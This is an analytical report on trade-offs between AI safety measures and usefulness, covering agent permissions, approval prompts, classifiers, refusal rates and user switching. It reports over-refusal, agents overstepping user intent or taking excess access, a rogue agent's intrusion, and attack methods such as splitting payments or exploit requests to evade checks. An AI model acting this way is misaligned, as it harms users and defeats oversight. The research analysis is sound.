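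### Permission limits for coding agents

Companies often apply the same access rules to every program on a machine instead of tailoring them to each task. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much such rules hindered 12 coding agents. Each agent attempted 89 tasks three times with full access, three times without administrator rights, and three times under a strict policy that also blocked most websites and made most of the file system read-only.

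Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strict policy. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 percentage points and its cost rose by 21%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167%, so a company that looked only at success rates would have missed most of its loss.

Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible for any model because the policy blocked something the task required. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents rarely gave up early; more often they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. In one task that Davidovich and colleagues ran 100 times under each condition, the success rate stayed at 84% but the median cost almost tripled, mainly because the agent built workarounds.

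The policy reduced the agents' success mainly on tasks where the benchmark's own solution no longer worked. On the 50 tasks where that solution still worked under the policy, the success rate barely changed. On the 32 where the researchers had to write a new one, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before deploying an agent, a company could check which of its own tasks have solutions that still work under its policy.

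The policy was deliberately generic. It allowed 205 websites that developers commonly use, and the researchers did not add others that particular tasks needed. Permissions fitted to each task would have avoided some of the losses, but someone would have had to work out what those permissions should be. The study didn't measure how many attacks the policy would have stopped.

### Approvals that people don't read

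Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and command, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Even users who read every prompt might approve nearly all of them, because most of the commands are probably safe.

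The same article reports a more direct test, in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but the decline within sessions suggests that repeated prompts wear people down.

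Approval prompts give no protection when users find them too annoying to keep on, and many users avoid them altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt had not made clear what the command would do.

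Asking for approval less often may work better. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, although they may reject many of those plans because they are poor rather than dangerous. If an agent is paying an invoice, one question showing the supplier, account number and amount would be more useful than separate questions about opening the mailbox, reading the file and making the payment.

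The remaining questions still have to cover the real risks. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes an attack that splits a large payment into pieces too small to need approval. The attack always succeeded without a limit on the total and never succeeded with one.

Anthropic's alternative is a classifier that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and the testers caught only six that it missed. It did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

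### Small error rates over long tasks

When a system stops wrongly, a chatbot user loses one answer, but an agent's user can lose all the work done so far. The risk of a false alarm grows with each step of a task, as it does over a conversation. If false alarms are independent and any one of them ends the task, a rate of 1% per step would end about 39% of 50-step tasks. Many real tasks are about that long. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents took an average of 28 steps on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, and 33 on another coding benchmark. The longest runs reached 200 steps.

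| Wrongful stops per step | Tasks lost at 28 steps | At 50 steps | At 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11% | 18% | 55% |
| 1% | 25% | 39% | 87% |
| 8.5% | 92% | 99% | almost 100% |

The top and bottom rows use the error rates of Anthropic's classifier. Its quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of actions in a sample of employees' work, which would make long tasks nearly impossible. A slower second check of the flagged actions reduced the rate to 0.4%. Even that rate would end more than half of 200-step tasks if every stop were final. Keeping the loss below 5% would require no more than about one wrong flag per 4,000 steps.

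When the classifier blocks an action, Anthropic's system tells Claude why and lets it look for a safer way to continue the task. The system turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of actions and Claude recovered from 80% of those blocks, about 10% of 50-step tasks would end early, compared with 39% if every wrongful block ended the task.

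Agents differ a lot in how well they recover after a blocked action. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on simulated airline and retail customer service. When at least one action was blocked, the better model completed 21% of its airline tasks, and success on the retail tasks was close to zero. Many of those blocks were justified, and some of the tasks would have failed anyway, so the figures probably understate how often an agent recovers from a wrongful block. The checking also at least doubled the text the models processed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that nobody has independently replicated the study.

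*AgentGuard* (2026) reports that a guard added to Claude Code wrongly refused actions in 58 of 300 runs, and that the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 49% to 42%. Errors like these are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that retries a blocked action will often set off the same false alarm. As a result, some tasks are unaffected while others become practically impossible to complete.

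### Refusal as a permission that allows nothing

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that developers have applied a chatbot remedy to agents, which pose a different problem. When the harm is in a chatbot's answer, withholding the answer prevents it. With an agent, the same command to delete a user's account is harmless if the user authorized the deletion and harmful if an attacker requested it. Li and Zhao therefore judge an action by whether it does what the user intended, stays within the authority the user granted, and is free of an attacker's control.

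On this view, a refusal is a permission that allows nothing. A test that records only whether an agent refused or complied misses every option between no access and full access. It gives the same score to an agent that opened one folder and one that opened the whole account. It also makes an agent look safer when it refuses more, even though it gets less work done. Li and Zhao conclude that the alignment tax is "an artifact, not a price."

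The invoice task supports part of this argument. An agent that can pay known suppliers up to $500 is safer than one with full access and more useful than one that refuses all payments. Leaving it off the chart would make the trade-off look worse than it is. But the user still has to decide whether the agent can pay new suppliers, and that decision involves a trade-off between usefulness and safety under any scoring method.

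Hempel and colleagues' results show how much depends on the way a system sets its limits. All of these figures are for GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo:

| System | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82.7% | 47.0% |
| Progent | 78.2% | 11.5% |
| KAIROS | 85.1% | 2.7% |
| KAIROS, strict version | 42.7% | About the same as KAIROS |
| CaMeL with policies | 38.0% | 0.2% |

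Progent comes closest to what Li and Zhao recommend. A language model writes permission rules for each task from the user's request, and software enforces them. Progent reduced task completion by only 4.5 points, and KAIROS caused no measurable loss. When KAIROS's rules don't determine whether an action is safe, it holds the action back while the agent keeps working, and a second language model decides later. A strict version of KAIROS that refuses every such action completes half as many tasks.

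Limiting what an agent may do can therefore leave it almost as useful, but in these tests that required relying on a language model's judgment, which can be wrong. No system in the table would suit a customer who needed half the tasks done and would accept successful attacks in at most 1% of cases.

The losses are larger when an agent can't tell in advance what a task will require, because permissions written from the user's request can't cover unforeseen steps. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark of such tasks. Hempel and colleagues report that on the attacked versions, an unprotected GPT-4o agent completed 55.5%, KAIROS 37.1% and Progent 5.8%.

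Li and Zhao also claim that training can't make agents' actions safe, because a model never sees how much authority the user granted. Their main evidence is their own earlier paper, *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), which tested small models trained to resist prompt injection. Timeouts rose from 13% of tasks to 36% for Llama 3 with the training method that did the most damage, and from 50% to 99% for Mistral. The paper's reported rise from 13% to as much as 99% combines figures from the two models. Another defense, from Meta, raised timeouts by only one percentage point.

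The paper's completion rates also seem to count every task that didn't time out, whether or not the agent did it correctly. That would explain why the small Llama 3 model scored 86.6% on AgentDojo, while Hempel and colleagues measured 29.8% for a much larger Llama model. The experiments show that some defensive training badly damages small agents, but they don't show that all defensive training must do so.

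A developer can also write the user's permissions into the prompt, where the model can see them, and label everything that comes from a tool as untrusted. Training can then teach the model to act on that information. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use less authority. The share of cases in which it overstepped fell by 7 percentage points, and it kept its earlier abilities. They recommend using such training alongside outside limits, not in place of them.

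Outside limits are still necessary, because agents often take more access than they need. In 544 scenarios that *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites, 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. But choosing the right limit can be hard even for a person. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds that about 30% of tasks in Microsoft's permission system have no single smallest set of permissions. One set might let the agent read every message in one mailbox, while another lets it read only attachments, but in all mailboxes. Neither is narrower, so somebody has to choose which unnecessary access to allow or leave the task undone.

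## What a frontier chart tells the person who must choose, and what it hides

Someone must decide how much usefulness to give up for each constraint, but the people affected usually see only one finished version of a system. A developer could instead show them the whole frontier. In the earlier five-version example, a customer who knew only about version E could not tell that C was both safer and more useful. The chart would also show how much usefulness is lost with each further gain in safety. A regulator who planned to ask for slightly more safety than B offers would see that moving from B to C adds 0.10 of safety but loses 0.35 of usefulness.

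The chart also separates two questions that people tend to argue about together. Engineers can measure which combinations of safety and usefulness exist. Whether gaining 0.10 in safety is worth losing 0.35 in usefulness depends on what people need the system for and who would suffer if it failed. When a developer publishes only the version it chose, critics can't tell whether it built a poor system or made a choice they disagree with.

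Experts sometimes choose dominated options. Gamma Knife radiosurgery treats brain tumors by focusing many beams of radiation on chosen points. *A linear programming approach to inverse planning in Gamma Knife radiosurgery* describes software that kept the focal points from existing hand-made plans and recalculated the rest. In almost 60% of cases, the software found a plan that dominated the original.

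### Radiotherapy planners and their sliders

Little direct evidence shows whether frontier charts improve decisions about AI safety, but radiotherapy planners have used them for years, because a plan has to give a tumor enough radiation while sparing the organs around it. In conventional planning, a specialist sets goals, computes a plan, adjusts the goals and tries again. In multicriteria planning, software first computes a set of undominated plans. The planner then moves between them with sliders, one for each goal, and watches the dose change.

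Multicriteria optimization saves planners a lot of time. Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment*, had three novices plan treatments for 20 patients with head and neck cancer. The novices took 43 minutes per plan on average, while experienced planners had spent about 205 minutes on each conventional plan for the same patients. *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy* reports a smaller saving for stomach cancer, from a median of 91 minutes to 37.

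The novices' plans were about as good as the experts'. Two cancer specialists, who didn't know which plans were which, rated the novices' plans 3.6 out of 5 on average for general quality and the conventional plans 3.8. Chance could explain that difference. The novices' plans also spared one of the salivary glands more, which cut the estimated risk of a dry mouth from 27% to 19%. But when the specialists saw both plans for a patient side by side, they chose the conventional one 60% of the time, though with only 20 patients that could also be chance. The novices started from a template that drew on experience with the conventional plans, so their 43 minutes didn't include all of the work.

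In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017), physicians at Massachusetts General Hospital used sliders to make new treatment plans for 22 patients they had already treated, 12 with brain tumors and 10 with prostate cancer. Two weeks later, they compared each new plan with the one staff planners had originally made, without knowing which was which. A second physician, who had made none of the plans, also judged the prostate cases.

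| Who judged | Preferred the physician's plan | Preferred the staff planner's plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain: the planning physicians | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Prostate: the planning physician | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Prostate: the second physician | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The planning physicians preferred the staff planners' plans at least twice as often as their own, although the numbers are too small to rule out chance. They still valued the experience, and Müller and colleagues report that seeing one dose rise as another fell helped them understand the cases. With practice, a physician took about 7 minutes to make a prostate plan, the same as the estimated time for reviewing someone else's. For brain tumors, physicians' time fell by about 30%.

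This experiment can't show whether a frontier helps, because the staff planners had also used multicriteria software, so it compares two groups of people choosing from similar sets of plans. *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)* concludes that whether more personalized planning leads to better decisions for individual patients "remains to be seen." Choosing is also hard work, especially for physicians with little experience of it, according to *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning*.

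Specialists don't agree on which treatment plans are good. In *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment Among Radiation Oncologists*, five oncologists and four physicists scored 65 plans from 1 to 7. The median pair of experts gave the same score to only 28% of the plans. Two experts rescored all the plans and matched their own first scores in 52% and 40% of cases. The median pair agreed on whether a plan was acceptable 78.5% of the time, although agreement is easier with only two possible answers. People may therefore find it easier to agree on a safety requirement and a usefulness floor than on the best point between them.

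The time savings would carry over to AI only where new versions are quick to produce. A developer can change a filter's threshold in seconds, but training a new version of a model can take days. Even in radiosurgery, da Silva, Hernández Escobar and colleagues (2026) were still trying to compute hundreds of plans fast enough to explore while the patient waits, in *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto‐optimal radiosurgery treatment plans*.

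Radiotherapy differs from chatbot filtering in two larger ways. Software can calculate the dose to each organ from known physics, but nobody can calculate how often a chatbot will help a poisoner. The radiotherapy patient also receives both the benefit and the damage, whereas a company that chooses a looser filter gets the extra usefulness while strangers may suffer the harm.

### Charts of accuracy and fairness

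Software that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend offers a closer parallel. Making these predictions fairer to different groups can make them less accurate overall. In *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2019) built an interactive tool that shows this trade-off as a curve and lets users pick a model from it. They measured unfairness as disparity, the difference between two groups in the number of wrong predictions of a given kind.

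They recruited 301 people online and analyzed the answers of 286. One group had no tool, one saw the tool's results as colored dots, and one saw them as plain text. On two questions about trade-offs, the group without the tool got 37% right, the group with dots 56%, and the group with text 66%. The gap between dots and text could be due to chance.

People without the tool rated their own understanding at 5.3 out of 7, and the other groups' ratings were not significantly higher. The people without the tool seem not to have noticed how little they understood. A customer who has seen only one version of an AI system may also not realize that there was a choice to make.

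The tool did not bring people closer to agreement. Of those who used it, 22% chose the model with the least disparity, 17% chose the one with the fewest errors, and the rest chose something in between. The tool also made 22% of users trust the predictions more and 25% trust them less. One person lost confidence on learning that the settings "can be adjusted to create almost any type of results." Presentation may also matter. *Help or Hinder?* (2023) cites a study in which people judged a system to be less fair when they saw a scatterplot than when they read a text description.

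The study also shows why a chart needs a usefulness floor, since the shape of a frontier doesn't show where its options stop being worth having. At one setting, reducing the disparity between Black and White defendants from 158 to 21 raised the number of wrong predictions from 1,253 to 1,651. If those counts cover all 3,000 defendants in the dataset, the fairest model was wrong 55% of the time, more often than a coin toss would have been.

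Yu and colleagues also interviewed six experts in fields such as criminal law and public policy, who read the trade-offs without difficulty. One said that the tool "cannot help with the normative questions." No designer or judge used it for a real decision, and the online participants had nothing at stake in their choice of model. The results are good evidence that a frontier helps people understand a trade-off, but not that it helps them choose well.

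### Disasters too rare to plot

Safety scores come from a limited number of tests. A model that fails on one dangerous request in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests in a random sample. It would then appear at the same height on the chart as a model that fails once in a million. Scoring also usually counts every failure equally, so an answer that describes how to pick a lock counts as much as one that describes how to start an epidemic.

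Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to try to get Claude Fable 5.1 to write attacks on known software flaws. In about 74 hours, the testers never got a complete working attack from Fable alone. In four sessions, they did get one by splitting the job into requests that each looked harmless and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. Even so, a test that scores one answer at a time could have passed everything Fable wrote in those sessions and missed the failure.

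A developer can partly address this problem by plotting the highest failure rate consistent with its test results instead of the observed rate. If 1,000 tests produce no failures, that upper limit is about 0.3% at 95% confidence. The developer can also search for failures deliberately. Anthropic runs an automated attacker that can call a model up to 400 times, gets feedback on which calls the filter blocked, and can backtrack to try another approach. Such searches find weaknesses that random tests would miss, but they cover only the kinds of attack that their designers included.

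Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability, behavior under attack, and the developer's disclosures separately instead of combining them into one safety score. The chart is less tidy, but this keeps a good average from masking a serious weakness.

### Averages that hide who loses

*Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a LessWrong commentary, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of the harmless requests in Anthropic's test. The same model refused 33% of the harmless prompts in *RefusalBench*, an outside test of biological research prompts. A biologist who relied on the first figure would expect about two refusals in 1,000 harmless requests but might get hundreds.

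RefusalBench also shows how much models with similar safety scores can differ. All five models in this table refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 95% |

These rates are approximate because each column is based on only 47 prompts, run five times on each model, and because language models judged the replies. But sampling error can't explain a gap between 3% and 91%, or between 0.23% and 33%.

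The remedy is to publish separate results for each field and group of users, although this takes more work and more test questions. Anthropic had some of this information for Opus 4.5, whose refusals occurred mainly on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

### Image models that lose the details

A usefulness score can also be too coarse to detect a loss. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to stop an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, from producing sexual images. Researchers usually use two scores to measure how much such changes reduce the generator's usefulness. FID measures how closely a collection of generated images resembles real ones, and a lower score means a closer resemblance. CLIPScore measures how well each image matches its prompt overall.

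Neither checks the details. If the prompt asks for a bird with a yellow beak, an image of a bird with a gray one can still score well. Yousaf and colleagues therefore used TIFA, a test in which another model answers questions about each image, such as how many objects it contains and what color they are. It has more than 25,000 questions about some 4,000 prompts. These are some of the results, with the average success rate of attempts to get sexual images:

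| Version | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore | TIFA | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 67.6% |
| RECE | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 18.1% |
| DES | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| Adv-Unlearn | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 0.4% |
| SAGE | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 1.2% |

DES made the model much safer and, judged by FID, slightly better. But the model's TIFA score fell by 4.7 points on average and by 13 points on prompts about food. Suppose a customer needed a TIFA score of at least 74 and a success rate of at most 5%. None of the eight existing methods that Yousaf and colleagues tested met both standards, so capability had collapsed for that customer, but a chart based on FID would not have shown it.

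The word "illusion" is too strong for CLIPScore, though. It ranked the eight existing methods in the same order as TIFA, apart from one tie. A developer could have used it to pick the least damaging method, but not to measure the damage or identify which prompts it affected.

SAGE, Yousaf and colleagues' method, adds two penalties to DES. They found that safety training had squeezed the model's internal representations of different prompts closer together and changed which prompts were neighbors, so that "three golden retrievers" might end up nearer to "cat." The first penalty discourages the squeezing, and the second keeps similar prompts close. The first alone raised the TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5, which supports their explanation. The second alone raised it to 76.0 but let 1.7% of attempts succeed. Using both gave a score of 75.4 and a success rate of 1.2%, so a developer still has to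 choose between slightly more detail and slightly more safety.

### Methods that nobody has tried

SAGE also shows how quickly a frontier can go out of date. A measured frontier shows only the best of the methods tried so far. Before SAGE, nobody had built an image model that was both safe and accurate enough for the customer in the example, who would have wrongly concluded that such a model was impossible. A regulator who treats a measured frontier as a permanent limit may set a requirement too low.

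In some fields, researchers can calculate the real limit. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) works out the frontier for systems that make a yes-or-no decision based on a prediction, such as whether to grant a loan. The result covers all possible decision rules and a broad class of fairness measures. A bank could use such a result to tell whether its rule was as good as possible or only better than its competitors' rules.

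No comparable result exists for chatbots, which can give countless answers to the same request. A developer can at least date its chart and list the methods it tried. A frontier based on three training runs is much weaker evidence of a limit than one that has barely moved after years of work by several laboratories.

### What system cards reveal

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For each of five models, Anthropic's September 2026 card gives the share of harmful requests that got a safe reply and the share of harmless requests on sensitive subjects that the model refused. Both tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic ran them once on the model alone and once with the instructions it uses on Claude.ai.

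| Model | Safe replies, model alone | Over-refusal, model alone | Safe replies, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | – | – |

This is nearly enough to draw a chart, and it is useful. Without the instructions, Fable 5 dominates both Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The instructions made Fable 5.1 much safer but caused a few more refusals.

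Small differences on the chart also need care. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic ran these tests without its extra filters, so the 0.15-point gap between their safety scores is presumably chance. On Claude.ai, Fable 5 joins Fable 5.1 on the frontier only because its safety score is 0.01 points higher, far less than the margin of error of 0.07 or 0.08. Fable 5 also over-refuses more often, and that difference is well outside the margins. A buyer should therefore treat Fable 5.1 as the better version. Drawing each version as a region the size of its margin of error would make this obvious.

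Scores on the usefulness measure are already close to the maximum. A model that refuses none of the harmless prompts can't score any higher, even if it still refuses many of a virologist's questions. The results also leave out the filters, which cause most of the problems for such users. Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" on sensitive topics for Fable 5 in its June 2026 card, while the model's filter was blocking almost all biology questions.

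Readers can't safely compare scores from different system cards, because Anthropic regularly updates its tests and warns that the same model's results vary between cards. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Opus 4.1 gave safe replies to 98.76% of harmful requests. The figure was 99.78% for Opus 4.5 and 96.34% for Opus 5, but the drop may reflect changes in the tests. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend long-running comparisons that keep the versions fixed.

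Some cards give only the direction of a change. Anthropic said that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused harmless requests more often. That sounds like a move along the frontier, but a customer would need to know the size of both changes to decide whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

### Who chooses the axes

The company that publishes a chart usually decides what counts as safe and what counts as useful. Fable 5.1 scored lower on safety mostly because of its answers to questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name a dose for injection but explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic graded such answers strictly and marked many as harmful even when they discouraged drug use. A public health worker might count the same answers as useful, which would move Fable 5.1 to a different place on the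 chart.

thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, makes a related complaint about OpenAI, whose mental health tests measure whether a reply broke the company's policy, not whether it helped the person. A model could get a perfect score on such a test with cautious replies that do nobody any good.

Outside testers also make value judgments. RefusalBench treats a high refusal rate on dual-use prompts as good, so Claude's 100% counts in its favor and Gemini's 17% counts against it. A scientist who does dual-use work would judge those rates the opposite way. No choice of axes is neutral, but testers who publish their prompts and the models' replies let readers score the replies by their own standards.

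### A chart fit for an informed choice

In August 2026, Anthropic illustrated the change to Fable 5's biology filter with a diagram. It arranges requests from clearly harmless on the left to clearly harmful on the right, with a safety margin and dual-use requests in between. The filter blocks everything to the right of a boundary, which moves from position A, far to the left, to position B. The diagram explains the policy well.

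The diagram has no scale, however, so it doesn't show how many requests fall between A and B. A single line also can't show the filter's mistakes, whether harmless requests it blocks or harmful ones it misses. A biologist therefore can't use the diagram to estimate how often Fable would be available, nor can a regulator use it to judge how much the change reduced safety.

Anthropic came closer to a real comparison in September, when it put Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in one table of results for the first time, as *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through a computer's command line. According to paddo, the cybersecurity safeguards caused this loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The gap measures how much performance the safeguards removed on this test, but a buyer would also need to know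 how much harm they prevented.

An informative chart would plot the product as customers receive it, with its filters on, at several levels of strictness. It would include the weaker model that answers blocked requests, since many users will get that model's answers. It would give each point a margin of error and show separate results for groups such as biologists and security researchers. The test questions would stay the same across releases, and someone other than the developer would choose at least some of them.

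Readers also need to know how common harmful requests are. On Claude.ai, the added instructions cut Fable 5.1's harmful replies from 5.33% of harmful requests to 0.47%, while refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects rose from zero to 0.34%. If one in 100 requests on those subjects is harmful, the instructions cause about seven needless refusals for each harmful reply they prevent. If the share is one in 1,000, they cause about 70. A reasonable person might accept the instructions in the first case but not the second, even though the harmful-reply and refusal rates are the same in both.

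A developer could object that so much detail would help attackers. Overall error rates reveal little about how to get past a filter, but attackers could target a kind of request that they knew the filter often missed. The developer could give the miss rates for each kind of request only to independent auditors and publish the rest. Figures on how often a filter blocks harmless work are less sensitive, and they are the ones a biologist most needs before paying for a model.

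## What developers and users do when safety is expensive

When a filter keeps blocking a biologist's questions, the biologist can ask another company's model instead. If that model is less safe, the filter has moved the risk without removing it, and may have increased it. If this substitution argument is right, capability collapse is a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

The argument depends on how many people switch and how dangerous their new system is. Suppose a developer's AI agent would cause 4 serious accidents a year per million users without constraints and 1 with them, while a rival's agent causes 10. If a share *f* of the users leave for the rival because of the constraints, the number of accidents per million people is

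(1 − *f*) × 1 + *f* × 10

This exceeds 4 if more than a third of the users leave. If a tenth leave, it is 1.9, so the constraints still prevent about half of the accidents.

If the rival's agent also causes 4 accidents per million, the same as the developer's own agent without constraints, the total returns to 4 only if every user leaves. The constraints might then be pointless, but they couldn't make things worse. Substitution can raise the total above 4 only if the rival's system is more dangerous than the unconstrained version of the one it replaces. Otherwise, the damage has to come later, for instance because a careful developer loses the money and influence it needs to affect how others build AI.

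How much risk users add by switching to a less safe system also depends on the kind of harm. Any user can have an accident with an unsafe agent, so everyone who switches to one adds some risk. But an honest virologist who switches to an unfiltered model doesn't make a deliberate biological attack more likely. A filter meant to stop attackers fails if they can get an equally capable model elsewhere, no matter how many honest users stay.

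### Evidence that users switch

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack with commercial language models. Their filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

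This switch probably made nobody less safe, because Hugging Face ran the model on its own computers, and the attacker's data and the credentials in the log never left the company. Hugging Face said the experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. OpenAI, whose technology the rogue agent used, then gave Hugging Face vetted access to its models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026).

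Some users go back to an older model. SC Media quoted Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, who still used Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis of attack code.

Both examples come from security work, which sets off filters far more often than most work. Other companies seem to switch for different reasons. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees named cost, customization and performance close to that of the best models as the main reasons. DoorDash's co-founder had earlier described a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI as "better quality" at a "cheaper cost," according to Fortune (2026).

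This suggests that safety constraints are not the main cause of the trend, though they may still be one cause. The investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which do little work in fields that safety filters restrict, such as virology. The committees' chairmen had also listed capability, cost and customization in a July letter to DoorDash, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), so the finding may partly reflect what they expected. Safety may be part of some of these reasons, since customizing a model can include removing its refusals, and customers may see a model that refuses too often as worse. Safety filters explain little of the price difference, since Anthropic's newest design probably adds less than 1% to computing costs.

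The evidence of switching is weaker for image generators. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had, and more people adopted these competitors. Leike mentions this case in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* but cautions that the products differed in other ways.

Studies show that people dislike refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed nearly 50,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Answers that refused on ethical grounds won less often than ordinary answers. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate a series of true answers, false answers and refusals. They were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they recognized that the false answers were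 less accurate. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent.

The refusals in that experiment were about missing or conflicting information, so people might react differently to a refusal on safety grounds. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested refusals of potentially harmful requests on 480 people. Giving general information without the details needed to act on it reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give answers of this kind. But a user who dislikes an answer may still keep using the model, so we can't get a value for *f* from these studies.

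### How dangerous the alternatives are

CBS News reported that open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight. The House committees warned that anyone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An American developer had reported in September 2026 that the model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

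Filters on American models now do little to stop attacks within the Chinese model's abilities, but they still hinder defenders. Filters can still prevent attacks that require a stronger model. By September, Anthropic had Mythos 5.1, and unfiltered public access to it would have let attackers do more. The Chinese model therefore weakens the case for some filters, but it doesn't show that those filters increase total risk.

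Much of the switching involves little danger of this kind. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The committees worry that such models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, which could matter a great deal in a power grid's control room but would do limited harm in the summary of a refund request.

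A developer that loosens its filters to keep customers may also help its rivals improve their models by giving them more to copy. The committees wrote that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models and copy their abilities.

### What competition does to safety

Leike thinks a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive because customers can easily move between companies that offer similar models. But some customers can't switch easily. DoorDash estimated that it could take six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. A customer like that will put up with new restrictions for a while, but will also be slow to come back after leaving.

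*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a June 2026 post on the EA Forum, argues that developers could avoid most of the competitive problem by using expensive safeguards only on tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which it estimates make up under 1% of all tasks. Safeguards that make 1% of tasks eleven times as expensive (a 1,000% tax on those tasks) would raise the total bill by only 10%. This would help most customers, but not a virologist whose whole job falls within that 1%. The developer would also still need a reliable way to recognize the dangerous tasks.

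Competition can also make developers less careful before they have any customers. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which every team considers the worst outcome.

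Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is just as happy for another team to succeed. At 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the teams settle on

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

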